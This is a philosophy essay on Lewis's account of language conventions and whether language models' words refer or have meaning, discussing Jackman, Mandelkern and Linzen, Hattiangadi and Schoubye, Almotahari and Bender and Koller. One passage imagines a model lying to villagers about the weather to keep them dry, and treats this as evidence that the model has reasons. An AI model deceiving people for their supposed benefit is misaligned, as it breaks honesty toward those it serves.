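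### Jackman's case against Lewis

Jackman argues that Lewis's account presupposes speakers who are "conceptually autonomous", meaning that each knows without anyone's help what it takes for her words to apply. Lewis finished *Convention* in 1968, when philosophers still commonly assumed that speakers were autonomous in this sense.

Let L* be the function that swaps the meanings of "sut" and "gan" and otherwise agrees with L. Lewis's first condition requires a regularity of truthfulness and trust in L, but whatever the young villager can say from his own knowledge of the weather is as truthful in L* as in L. Bert's case is worse, because his usage fits a rival language better than it fits English. The second condition also raises a problem, because an old lookout who saw hail and called "gan", as L* allows, would not surprise the villager. The villager's expectations therefore allow episodes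 that violate L, which Lewis's test rules out.

Lewis can reply that being truthful only requires trying. We could divide the village into the learned, who can tell hail from graupel, and the vulgar, who cannot. The learned meet the conditions for L without help. A vulgar lookout can try to be truthful by asking one of the learned before calling. The young villager expects nobody to keep calling "gan" after the learned have objected. Once the imagined episodes include such objections, many of the episodes that fit L* no longer fit his expectations.

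Jackman has two objections to this. First, someone in Putnam's position knows he needs help, but Bert thinks he has mastered "arthritis", so it would not occur to him to ask. Second, in some cases there is nobody to ask, as with "water" in the eighteenth century or with names when everyone who knew their bearers is long dead.

I put more weight on the second objection. Lewis allowed expectations to be merely potential, and Bert accepts the correction as soon as he hears it, which suggests he was already disposed to defer. With "water" there was no correction to accept. Even if we appeal to what people would have said to a chemist from the future, what that chemist should tell them depends on the liquid in their rivers, which is not part of their expectations.

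In *General Semantics*, Lewis also suggested treating the causal history by which a speaker acquired a name as a further coordinate of context, like the day on which someone says "today". The name might then have a constant meaning and pick out its bearer relative to that history. Its meaning would depend only on what is in the speaker's mind, as Lewis preferred, but which bearer it picks out would also depend on the causal history.

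Jackman replies that competent speakers know a rule for getting from "I" or "now" to what it picks out, but have no such rule for telling John from Peter. This reply does not seem decisive, because a prisoner who has lost count of the days can still use "today" to talk about a day he could not identify.

His other objection is harder to meet. The examples go well beyond names, so most words would need the extra coordinate. What remains constant then either has very little content or is not shared by all speakers. If "uranium" just means "whatever stands at the origin of my use of this word", everyone shares the meaning, but every such word has the same sort of meaning. If we add what each speaker believes about uranium, an economist and a metallurgist have different meanings, and L is no longer the language of a population.

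Lewis's definition may not need to settle how words get their references. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise the possibility of two communities that both speak L, although names are linked to their bearers by causal chains in one and by speakers' ideas of the bearers in the other. The definition could be right about both communities and leave another theory to explain how the names refer. That would give up part of Lewis's ambition, because speakers' expectations would no longer determine that their language is L rather than L*.

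Jackman's own proposal is that people share a language as they share a cooperative project, whose members depend on one another's contributions, rather than as two unconnected people might share a haircut. He thinks speakers coordinate largely because they believe that there are correct and incorrect ways of using their words, and that some people know more than others about which ways are correct.

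Jackman also cites a real community that resembles Burge's imaginary one. The linguist Dan Everett told him that the Pirahã of the Amazon thought each language belonged to its own group and believed they couldn't speak any other. Even after years of Everett's visits, they were astonished when he joined their conversations in Pirahã. Jackman would still call their practice a convention, because if they came to see it as arbitrary, something like Lewis's six conditions could sustain it. This amendment keeps much of what is attractive in Lewis's account but requires less of speakers.

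### Borrowed words in a language model

If people can use "elm" without being able to recognise an elm, perhaps a language model can too. A model trained only on text has never seen or touched a tree. Many critics conclude that its words cannot refer to anything, because it has access only to the forms of words, and forms alone do not determine what words stand for.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond with two cases. In the first, ants wandering in the sand happen to trace a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts someone the same sentence. Luke has said something false, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have not said anything at all.

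Luke's only information about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one false sentence that he has just read. If the name "Peano", as Luke uses it, referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. It refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model's training text also consists of what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of referential use", and these histories can fix what a word refers to even if its user has no access to them.

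They do not claim to have shown that a model's words refer. They argue that this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, which they leave open. The model might have to intend to use words as the community does. They allow such an intention to be "lightweight", as it must be in a child who has never thought about reference or communities, but they think ants clearly lack it. To show that isolation from the world alone does not prevent reference, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. When Izzy writes "Get me out of here!" or repeats the mistake about Peano, most people would say that he has joined our speech community and that his words refer.

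This is a strong reply to the argument from isolation, but it shows less about competence. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers, and a word can refer without its producer understanding anything. The newcomer on the pass who repeats his neighbour's calls may be passing on a meaningful "sut" even if he doesn't understand it.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a commentary on the paper, Baggio and Murphy accept something like this conclusion for only a narrow class of words. Names and terms for natural kinds, such as "water", are the standard examples in this tradition. Where the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead is less clear, and they suggest that it would lead to concepts, not to things in the world. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" need a speaker with a place, a time and companions. Baggio and Murphy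 ask where a model is, since its "here" would have to pick out that place. They also point out that models process tokens, which need not be words with histories. For example, one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness".

The restriction seems right for "here" and "us", but probably too strict for the rest. "Arthritis" covers a mixed group of ailments that doctors class together, so Bert can defer to them even though no causal chain links the word to a single thing. Jackman thinks that deference extends to most of the language. People who know little about politics may well defer when they use "democracy".

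More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy think that only people refer, not words, and that people can communicate because their individual languages overlap. But they still want to be able to check what models produce. If "Peano taught in Bologna" had no meaning apart from what each reader gave it, nobody could simply call it false. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano, or about electrons, without the model or its words referring to them. Aboutness will often work as well as reference for checking the text.

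### Whether meaning needs the producer's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning depends on intentions that a model cannot have.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with an ambiguous sentence. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be saying that a cricket bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined which meaning her sentence had, even though her hearers had good reason to prefer the other.

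They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks belongs to infinitely many possible languages, so something must connect a particular use with one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canadian English and about a car in British English, and on their view it is the speaker's intention that settles which she is speaking. (She cannot intend just anything, because she must have some reason to think that her audience will understand.)

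The intentions can be implicit. A speaker has a system of concepts that correspond to her words, and her intention to say something consists in the role the corresponding thought plays in causing her to say it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, citing Evans and Davies, require something close to tacit grasp. They argue that models lack it because training rewards only predicting tokens, and because a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

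They reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that deference is itself something a speaker intends. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the causal view of names, pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. To borrow a reference, he must intend to use the name as the person he heard it from did. A general intention to speak as the community does would also not settle which sense of "bat" a speaker means, since the community uses the word in both senses. Sita could defer on the sense if she repeated an overheard remark without knowing which kind of bat the original speaker meant, but such cases are rare.

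Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's answers seem meaningful because readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model produces a sentence containing the word "bats", the reader assumes that it concerns animals because only that reading is relevant, and she may learn something true. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, by contrast, has its original meaning because Carson intended one and the machine preserved her text.

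The argument from ambiguity seems sound where a word has several meanings and only the speaker's intention could settle which is meant. It does not show that an intention is needed where the community's use leaves only one candidate. If the newcomer on the pass calls "mip" with no thought of its meaning, villagers who know nothing about him will pack capes, and if the sky is clear they will say he was wrong, not that his call was meaningless. In Lewis's framework, the ants' sentence about Peano is false *in English*, considered as a function, but the ants have no relation to English that makes it, rather than some other function, the one to judge them by. The practice around the newcomer may supply that relation for him.

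The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers a model starts with. In most language models, later stages combine these numbers with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" leads to different internal activity after a mention of caves than after a mention of cricket. Describing the tokeniser cannot settle whether any of that activity counts as an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the same patterns of words as English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English* text would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English, so models are not sensitive to meaning. But Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are also internally alike, and their words still differ in meaning. The English* case shows that a model's internal state does not determine what its words mean, which anyone who believes in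 deference already accepts.

### Lewis's conditions applied to a model

We can make the question of whether a model belongs to the community more definite by asking whether it could be party to a convention in Lewis's sense. Lewis sets six different conditions, and evidence about one may not bear on the others.

Conformity requires more than a high proportion of true sentences, since the echoing newcomer's calls may be true as well. A better sign of truthfulness would be a model fitting its calls to instrument readings from the pass, even when familiar texts would suggest different weather. Calls that followed the usual wording whatever the readings were would count against truthfulness. The test for trust is whether the model plans for rain or snow after receiving "mip". Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, notes that Lewis's 1969 account required only truthfulness and wonders whether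 he had good reason to add trust. The addition matters for models, because a model's reports could be reliable even if it took in nothing from the reports people gave it.

Lewis's second condition requires a belief that others conform, and in the version Jackman quotes, that belief must come from experience of their past conformity. A model's training text is a vast record of other people's use, but the model may have formed expectations about people or only about text. If we told a model with expectations about people that the villagers on duty today read the calls by L', it should switch to L' so that the villagers would understand. If it kept calling in L, or switched only for wordings much like its training examples, that would suggest it had learned only which sentences go together.

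The expectation must also give the speaker a reason to conform. In discussing habit, Lewis asked whether a person would override a habit once it stopped serving her desires. A model tasked with keeping villagers dry might call "tok" in the rain if it learned that they would otherwise go out. That would be a lie in L, but it would be better evidence than perfect honesty that the model had reasons for its calls. Those who think that models have no desires will say that models have no reasons, however they behave.

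The fourth condition, a preference that everyone conform, is the hardest to establish. A model can easily be made to write that it hopes people will use words properly, because people have written many such sentences. It would be stronger evidence if the model corrected misuse even when this interfered with its other tasks. The fifth condition does not concern the model's mind. A regularity of using L' would have served as well, and developers could have trained the model on text in L'.

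The mutual knowledge condition applies to people as well as models. A model might meet its part of the condition in the weak sense Lewis allowed, if it could work out who knows what when asked. But many people, presumably including Hattiangadi and Schoubye, deny that models are truthful or trusting, so it is hardly common knowledge between people and models that both conform. The human population may still use L, because the conditions have to hold only nearly always, but it is harder to count a model among its members. According to Jackman, Lewis wrote in 1969 that apparent exceptions to common knowledge might better be left out of the population.

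Lewis also allowed that someone can use L in a derivative sense. He considered a population in which everybody lies. By his definition this population does not use L, because it has no convention of truthfulness in L. But each liar may falsely believe that he belongs to a truthful population, and Lewis counted such a liar as using L in the derivative sense. Lewis compared the liar to a madman who behaves as a member of a population using L, although he has only imagined its other members.

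In this sense a model could use L without being reliable or accepted by anyone, as long as it believed it belonged to a population that uses L and behaved accordingly. A perfectly accurate model without that belief would not be using L. The case that a model uses L therefore depends almost entirely on something like the second condition, which is close to Mandelkern and Linzen's lightweight intention to speak as the community does.

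Jackman points out that this does not help Bert, whose beliefs about how people use "arthritis" fit a language other than his community's. It would help if Bert needed to believe only that he speaks whatever language his neighbours speak, but then a model might qualify while representing very little internally.

### From respect for hearers to the concept of truth

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives a reason from ethics for doubting that models are competent. His argument begins with Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity in which the participants adapt what they say to an accepted purpose.

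1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give the hearer's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
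5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day models cannot make assertions.
7. Anyone competent with the concept "true in English" knows how to regulate assertions so as to achieve their aim, which is to say what is true.
8. Present-day models do not know how to do this, because doing it is a way of showing discursive respect.
9. So they lack the concept.

Almotahari ends with the challenge of explaining how a model could know what an English sentence means without understanding what it is for the sentence to be true, but does not claim that nobody can meet it.

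Almotahari argues for the second premise indirectly. If one partner in a joint project shows respect and the other does not return it, the second is "mooching". So if a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect in return. But while I owe you an apology or an explanation if I walk away when you are mid-sentence, I owe a model nothing if I close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the model had no discursive respect for me, and suggests that this is because it cannot suffer the kind of harm that disrespect does to a person.

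He bases the seventh premise on Dummett's comparison of truth with winning at chess. Someone could sort final positions into wins and other outcomes without understanding what winning is. To understand it, she must also know that players aim to win. Likewise, someone who sorted sentences into two groups would not grasp truth unless she knew that speakers aim to assert the true ones.

The step from what we owe a model to what it can do seems the weakest. A lookout whom nothing can hurt or insult could still think carefully about what each villager needs to know and choose her calls accordingly. A villager who walked off mid-call would do her no wrong, yet she would have exactly the disposition that the first premise describes. Lewis also gives some reason to separate cooperation from obligation. In a passage that UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014) sets for discussion, he agrees that truthfulness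 among decent people is a social contract and adds that it can also be a convention. His six conditions don't include any obligation to others.

Almotahari could answer that the invulnerable lookout is not a partner, because cooperation involves fair terms from which both sides benefit. But then the fifth premise becomes much less plausible. Almotahari supports it by saying that if we learned a speaker was indifferent to our goals, we would lose the justification her assertion gave us. This lookout is not indifferent, and villagers can learn about the weather from her as well as from anyone. So if cooperation requires vulnerability, speakers don't seem to need cooperation to pass on knowledge, and if it doesn't, the closed browser tab is not evidence that models can't cooperate.

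The eighth premise faces a different difficulty. Almotahari recognises that people can know how to do something they are unable to do, as a violinist with an injured hand does. He replies that the violinist only needs an impediment removed, whereas a model would need something added. But a lookout who was born without any concern for other people, and who deceives the village whenever it suits her, would also need something added before she could have discursive respect. Yet she could not deceive anyone unless she knew which calls are true and how honest lookouts choose them, so it would be strange to deny her the concept of truth. Almotahari grants that people who talk without caring about truth usually know how truth ought to regulate what they say.

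Perhaps the best way to defend him is to give up his conclusion about concepts and keep the one about assertion. On his account, to assert something is to give one's word, and we can reasonably doubt that something can give its word if nobody can wrong it or hold it responsible. A model might then pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as macaques do with their signals. That would be an interesting difference between models and people, but it would not show that a model fails to understand sentences. On Soames's view, a small child may understand sentences before she has any concept of truth.

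Almotahari also argues that models do not belong to a linguistic community, because its members can speak cooperatively with one another and models cannot. On his view, Bert can think about arthritis despite his mistake because he is a member and can defer to the community, and a model could not borrow the word in that way. But Almotahari denies that very young children take part in cooperative conversation in Grice's sense. If that kept them out of the community, they could not borrow meanings either. Yet a two-year-old who points at a fox and says "dog" has made a mistake about the fox, and her parents correct it.

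## Whether use settles which function is in play

Parents can correct a child who calls a fox a dog because they have a view about foxes, but nobody has a view about most sentences. In *Meaning Without Use* (1992), Lewis points out that hardly anyone writes a sentence of more than a hundred words, yet all but finitely many English sentences are longer than a million words. People therefore use only a tiny part of their language, and infinitely many functions agree with English on that part and differ elsewhere.

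If people speak English all the same, something must make English their language and not one of the others. It might be a grammar inside speakers. In that case tacit grasp does something that use cannot do, because it selects the function. It might instead be a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, such as one function's being simpler than its rivals. Or perhaps nothing selects a single function, and then competence can't require a grasp of the whole of L, since no fact makes L the speakers' language beyond the part they can use. (The problem differs from that of equivalent grammars, which all generate the same L.)

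### Trust in sentences nobody utters

Lewis took up this problem in "Languages and Language" in response to an objection from Schiffer. Let L+ contain every sentence of L and also some garbage, very long strings that nobody will ever utter, each with an arbitrary meaning. One piece of garbage in the village might be G, the word "mip" repeated 5,000 times. G is not a sentence of L, but in L+ it is true when something is falling. The lookouts never call G, so they never call it falsely, and the villagers expect that they never will. It seems to follow that the village is truthful and trusting in L+, and so uses L+, which is absurd.

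Lewis answered that expecting the lookouts not to utter a sentence does not amount to trusting them with it. To trust them, a villager must be able to take their uttering it as evidence that it is true. Lewis stated this as a condition on the villager's degrees of belief. The probability he gives to hearing the sentence uttered falsely must be well below the product of the probabilities he gives to hearing it at all and to its being false.

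Suppose that one morning the villager gives mild rain a chance of 50%, snow 40% and clear frost 10%. "Tok" then has an even chance of being true. He expects the lookout to call it on 40% of freezing mornings and, through error or mischief, on 1% of the others. His chance of hearing "tok" is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.205, and his chance of hearing it called falsely is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the calls had nothing to do with the weather, his chance of hearing a false call would be 0.205 × 0.5 = 0.1025, about twenty times higher, so he trusts the lookout with "tok".

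G could easily pass a weaker test. The villager thinks there is a 90% chance that something is falling, and he gives G a one-in-a-billion chance of being called, whatever the weather. His chance of hearing it falsely called is therefore one in ten billion, which is tiny and only a tenth of his chance of hearing it at all. But that equals his chance of hearing G multiplied by the 10% chance that nothing is falling, so G fails Lewis's condition. The villager is confident that G is true in L+ only because of what he already believes about the weather, and hearing G would not change that belief.

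### Long sentences with ordinary meanings

This answer works only if the real sentences of L pass the test that G fails. The philosopher John Hawthorne argued in 1990 that many of them do not. By then Lewis was stating his condition as a ratio, which has to be greater than one:

(chance that S is uttered if S is true in L) ÷ (chance that S is uttered if S is false in L)

According to Lewis, Hawthorne's objection was that people give some very long sentences exactly zero chance of being uttered. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined whether L assigns the sentence its ordinary meaning or a ridiculous one.

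Lewis denied that the chances of anyone uttering a very long sentence are zero. He thought it unlikely that anyone would utter a given hundred-word sentence, less likely that they would utter a thousand-word one, and less likely still a million-word one. These comparisons would make no sense if the chances all became zero after some point. Someone forced to choose would also rather bet on the thousand-word sentence than on the million-word one. Even if the laws of physics rule out uttering a long enough sentence, nobody can be absolutely certain what those laws are.

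But Lewis himself raised a worse difficulty. If you heard somebody utter an immensely long sentence full of clauses within clauses and references to "the former" and "the aforementioned", you would suppose that he was trying to set a record, filibustering, or out of his mind, not that he had worked out what the sentence meant and found it to be true. So he is nearly as likely to utter it if it is false as if it is true, and the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one. Setting aside jokes and filibusters doesn't help much, since a sincere speaker would lose his way in the sentence.

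The table compares four calls, using invented figures. The last call has an ordinary meaning in L, but a typical villager would not know how to interpret it.

| Call | Chance of utterance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief that it is true, before and after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tok" | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 50%, then 98% |
| "Tok" after six "ba"s | 4 in a billion | 0.1 in a billion | 40 | 50%, then 98% |
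| G, as a sentence of L+ | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 90%, then 90% |
| "Tok" after a million "ba"s | 1.01 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1.01 | 50%, then 50.2% |

The second row shows that rarity alone does no harm, since the villager would learn as much from that call as from plain "tok". The fourth row is a problem because, if a ratio of 1.01 is too low for trust, the million "ba"s drop out of the villagers' language along with the garbage.

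Keiser (2021), in *On Meaning Without Use*, describes the result as a dilemma. If a theory requires every sentence of a language to pass some real test of use, then nobody speaks English. If it tests only the sentences people deal with, then they speak English along with countless other languages that match it on those sentences but differ on others. Keiser thinks that dropping truthfulness and trust would not avoid the problem, because any theory that derives meaning from what people do and think will be limited by what they can do and think.

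### Straight and bent grammars

Lewis's solution in 1992 was to extrapolate from the sentences people use. Use fixes the meanings of those sentences, those meanings fix a set of rules, and the rules assign meanings to all the other sentences. The villagers' use of short calls shows that "ba" denies whatever follows it, so a call of a million "ba"s followed by "tok" is true when it is freezing, even though nobody will ever trust or distrust it.

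Lewis and Hawthorne had both thought of this solution earlier, but a puzzle in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) had put them off. In Kripke's example, a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, in which case she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both operations. If she replies that she was following a rule about counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. L+ raises a similar problem for sentences, since many different rules agree about everything the villagers have ever said.

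Lewis replied that some grammars are "straight", including any that a linguist would seriously propose, while others are "bent". His example of a bent grammar is a straight grammar of English plus a rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. He held that people can easily tell the two kinds apart, and that to extrapolate simply means to carry on by the straight rules. Because the part of English that people use is large and varied, he thought it reasonable to hope, though he had no guarantee, that all the straight grammars that agree on that part agree everywhere.

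Lewis didn't define "straight". He saw that it would be circular to define a straight rule as one that is short and simple to state in our words, since the theorist needs the distinction between straight rules and others to explain what words mean. He was willing to accept the distinction as basic if necessary, and he referred readers to his work on natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. This has encouraged the slogan that for Lewis meaning is use plus naturalness, which Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, treats as a heuristic and not as Lewis's theory.

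Rejecting the distinction would undermine more than Lewis's theory of language. Without it, the woman's past sums give her no reason to say 125, and nobody can generalise from experience, which is why Lewis traces the puzzle back to Nelson Goodman's work on induction. Critics could complain that Lewis has only named the solution, but if everyone needs the distinction anyway, he can hardly be faulted for using it here.

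Hawthorne replied again in 1993, and Schiffer also objected to the new solution. Staudacher reports three objections from Schiffer and notes that Hawthorne's paper contains a case like the first objection.

The first case is a population that processes its language with a huge but finite translation manual. The villagers might have memorised the meaning of every call of up to twenty words and be unable to interpret anything longer. Extrapolation still gives a meaning to a million "ba"s followed by "tok", although these people would hear it as noise. This is a good objection. Lewis can say that a linguist would find the same pattern in their calls as in anyone else's, but the villagers never use that pattern, and their practice would be the same if the longer calls meant nothing.

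In the second case the speakers have a bent grammar in their heads. Lewis had already considered this in a footnote and held that straight extrapolation would still give the right meanings. He thought that otherwise linguists who extrapolate from use would be engaged in "risky speculation about the secret workings of the brain". Schiffer thinks the bent grammar should determine the meanings.

The third objection is that several straight grammars may fit the same use. Linguists work in different frameworks, and two grammars could each be straight by its own framework's standards yet disagree about some remote sentence. Chomsky has made this point too. It challenges only Lewis's hope that the straight grammars agree everywhere, and it matters little if they mostly do.

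Schiffer proposes instead that whatever mechanism speakers use to translate sentences into thoughts determines the meanings of unused sentences. Staudacher favours this but does not think the mechanism could replace convention. If it did, a speaker with a private translation mechanism could make words mean whatever he liked, and the theory would not explain why people who live together usually understand one another. Staudacher thinks convention settles the meanings of the sentences people can use, and the mechanism settles the rest.

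### Two functions that agree up to twenty words

A small example shows how much an inner mechanism could settle. Let L20 agree with L on every sentence of up to twenty words and assign each longer sentence exactly the worlds that L leaves out. Twenty "ba"s followed by "tok" make a 21-word sentence. The "ba"s cancel in pairs, so the sentence is true in L when it is freezing and in L20 when mild rain is falling.

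If "mip", "tok" and "ba" are the only words, there are two sentences of each length and so forty of up to twenty words. With three kinds of weather that makes 120 verdicts, and L and L20 agree on all of them. An examiner who asked a villager for all 120 would have no evidence about which function was the villager's. Longer tests don't solve the problem, because for any number n there is a language Ln that agrees with L on sentences of up to n words and reverses its verdicts on longer ones. A test whose longest sentence has m words rules out every Ln with n less than m but none of the others.

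Looking inside the speakers might distinguish the two functions. Suppose one lookout, Ada, interprets calls with a mental switch that flips at every "ba". Another lookout, Bo, has the same switch plus a counter that flips it once more when a call goes beyond twenty words. They respond identically to all forty short calls. But if a neurologist found Bo's counter and set it to twenty just before Bo heard "mip", Bo would take the call to mean clear frost. Ada has no counter to set. So a short sentence can reveal the difference, provided that someone intervenes on the mechanism as well as listening to the answers.

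This does not yet show that the function depends on something other than use. Ada and Bo would also respond differently to a call of 21 words, and Staudacher notes that a stable disposition to understand an unuttered sentence in a certain way would be enough to distinguish the candidate functions. Lewis's account of expectations covered imagined episodes as well as real ones. An inner mechanism would have to determine the function by itself only for sentences too long for speakers to have stable dispositions towards them, and the mechanism is also unreliable for those sentences.

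Suppose Ada's switch sticks at one "ba" in a hundred. After n "ba"s, the chance that it is in the position L requires is ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ). That is 95% after five "ba"s, 83% after twenty, 57% after a hundred, and almost exactly 50% after a thousand. A real lookout would be less reliable still. Physically, the switch sometimes flips and sometimes sticks, and whether either counts as a mistake depends on which function the switch is supposed to be computing. Kripke made this argument about dispositions and machines in general. They are finite and sometimes go wrong, so to say how a machine would continue if it never broke or ran out of time, one must already have decided which function it was computing.

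Ada's switch fits L better than L20, despite Kripke's argument. When twenty "ba"s come before "tok", she agrees with L 83% of the time and with L20 only 17%. Anyone who says she is computing L20 has to explain why her mechanism starts to fail most of the time at the 21st word, when nothing in it has changed. L's advantage shrinks as the calls get longer, much as Lewis's ratio approached one, and after a thousand "ba"s it is negligible.

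Going from "the switch nearly always flips" to "the switch computes L for sentences of any length" also requires extrapolating, and preferring a straight description of the switch to a bent one. People who want an inner grammar to select the function therefore need Lewis's distinction as much as he does, although they apply it to brains rather than to what people say. Keiser makes a similar point about linguists. If speakers' abilities are finite, a grammar that matched them exactly would need a rule capping sentence length. Linguists leave out the cap because the grammar is more elegant without it, but a grammar chosen for its elegance extrapolates from what speakers can do instead of just describing it.

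### Whether anything has to select one function

Brian Loar, as Staudacher reports, denied in 1976 that there was a problem to solve, because strings nobody could understand are not part of anyone's language. Keiser defends a similar view with a case Hawthorne had used against Lewis. Two people speak languages that assign the same meanings to every sentence either of them could utter but differ on longer ones. Hawthorne observed that they would have no trouble talking to each other. Keiser infers that they share a language, which is the part on which the two functions agree. She sees no reason to include the longer sentences, because they play no part in explaining how people communicate.

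This has an odd consequence for grammar. If the village language stopped at twenty words, villagers could use "ba" to deny every sentence except the longest ones, which nobody could deny. Jonathan Bennett preferred an infinite language because it was simpler, and attributed people's failure with very long sentences to the limits of their minds. Staudacher answers that if people's mental grammar doesn't extend to those sentences, Bennett's explanation is false. The limit may not need to be sharp, however. *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) holds that the sentences of English may form a fuzzy set, to which strings belong less and less clearly as they get longer. It therefore rejects the inference that English has infinitely many sentences because a sentence like "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" can always take another clause and no clause is obviously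 one too many.

Lewis could accept much of this, because he thought that a real population uses a cluster of similar functions rather than exactly one. Some villagers may count the finest drizzle as something falling from the sky, others may not, and many will never have thought about it. In that case, no single set of worlds is the meaning of "mip" in the village.

Staudacher considers more mixed populations, with three groups of speakers. Suppose the first uses only "mip" and "tok", the second only "tok" and "sut", and the third only "sut" and "gan". No call is common to all three. But Lewis allows exceptions to a convention, and if two groups out of three are enough, the population as a whole uses "tok" and "sut".

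L and L20 differ more than the usual members of a cluster do, since they give opposite meanings to infinitely many sentences. Still, one could put both in the cluster and say that a sentence has a definite meaning only where the members agree. "Tok" after a thousand "ba"s would then have no definite meaning, just as "mip" has no definite truth value in drizzle. The villagers would lose nothing, because none of them can do anything with that call.

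If so, the need to select a function gives little support to the view that competence requires tacit grasp. A competent speaker has to cope with sentences she has never met, but her dispositions already settle how she takes one like "ba ba ba tok". An argument from selection requires that the remote sentences have definite meanings, which is doubtful, and that an inner mechanism supply those meanings without help from extrapolation, which a fallible mechanism can't do. Evans's evidence from learning and forgetting is a better reason to believe in tacit grasp, and it doesn't depend on sentences of a million words.

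Rival functions can also assign different meanings to short sentences. In another footnote Lewis imagines a population of theists who are sure that God knows everything. A certain sentence means in one language that Max likes cookies, and in another that God knows that Max likes cookies. The theists are as truthful and trusting in the second language as in the first, because they think it practically impossible for one meaning to be true and the other false. Lewis again appeals to the rules. The sentence contains words for Max, liking and cookies but none for God or knowing, so the first language is theirs.

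That works for a sentence with parts, but "mip" is a single word with no parts to analyse. If the villagers were equally devout, it might mean that something is falling or that God knows that something is falling. Lewis could say that the first meaning is simpler. But it also seems to matter which thought the villagers have when they hear the call and which they only infer from it, and that depends on what goes on inside them.

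## What a learner can recover from text alone

Villagers who wonder what "mip" means can look at the sky and at what people pack. Suppose Vera, in a distant city, has only a written log of every call made on the pass, in order, with no mention of weather, capes or ice spikes. A language model trained only on text is in much the same position. Could Vera work out that "mip" goes with {w1, w2}, or acquire something else that serves the same purpose?

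### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text would be enough. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call the observable marks, sounds or bytes of a language its form. They define conventional meaning as a relation

C ⊆ E × S

whose members pair an expression e with the standing meaning s that it keeps across contexts. They leave open what standing meanings are, provided one can interpret them, for instance by testing them for truth against a model of the world. For whole sentences, Lewis's L is a relation of this kind. A further relation, M, pairs expressions with what speakers intend to communicate by them, and a hearer uses C and her knowledge of the situation to work out that intention. Bender and Koller hold that form alone contains too little information for anyone to learn either relation.

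Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate the limits of learning from text alone with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can only reply with something B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. It has never seen a coconut or a rope, and couldn't pick either out from a row of objects.

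The story supports the prediction that the octopus will eventually fail to reply convincingly, because people keep finding new things to say and it can't memorise a reply to each. Bender and Koller typed A's plea about the bear into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day models would give sensible advice, so the prediction has proved a poor forecast of what such systems can write. But developers now also train models on feedback and often on pictures, and Bender and Koller exempted such training from their argument. The story also supports a claim about knowledge, that the octopus doesn't know what the words stand for, and better replies would not refute that claim.

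Bender and Koller also cite research on children, including a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. This seems to be weak support for their argument. Television supplies pictures as well as words, so the finding suggests that children need other people to interact with, but it doesn't show how much information text contains.

### Meaning as a role among internal states

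Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on a link to things. Everyone knows what a postage stamp is, but nobody has considered in advance every stamp a country could issue, such as one made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. We know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept gets its content from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards became a way to pay, everyone understood at once that the cards could be used to buy stamps.

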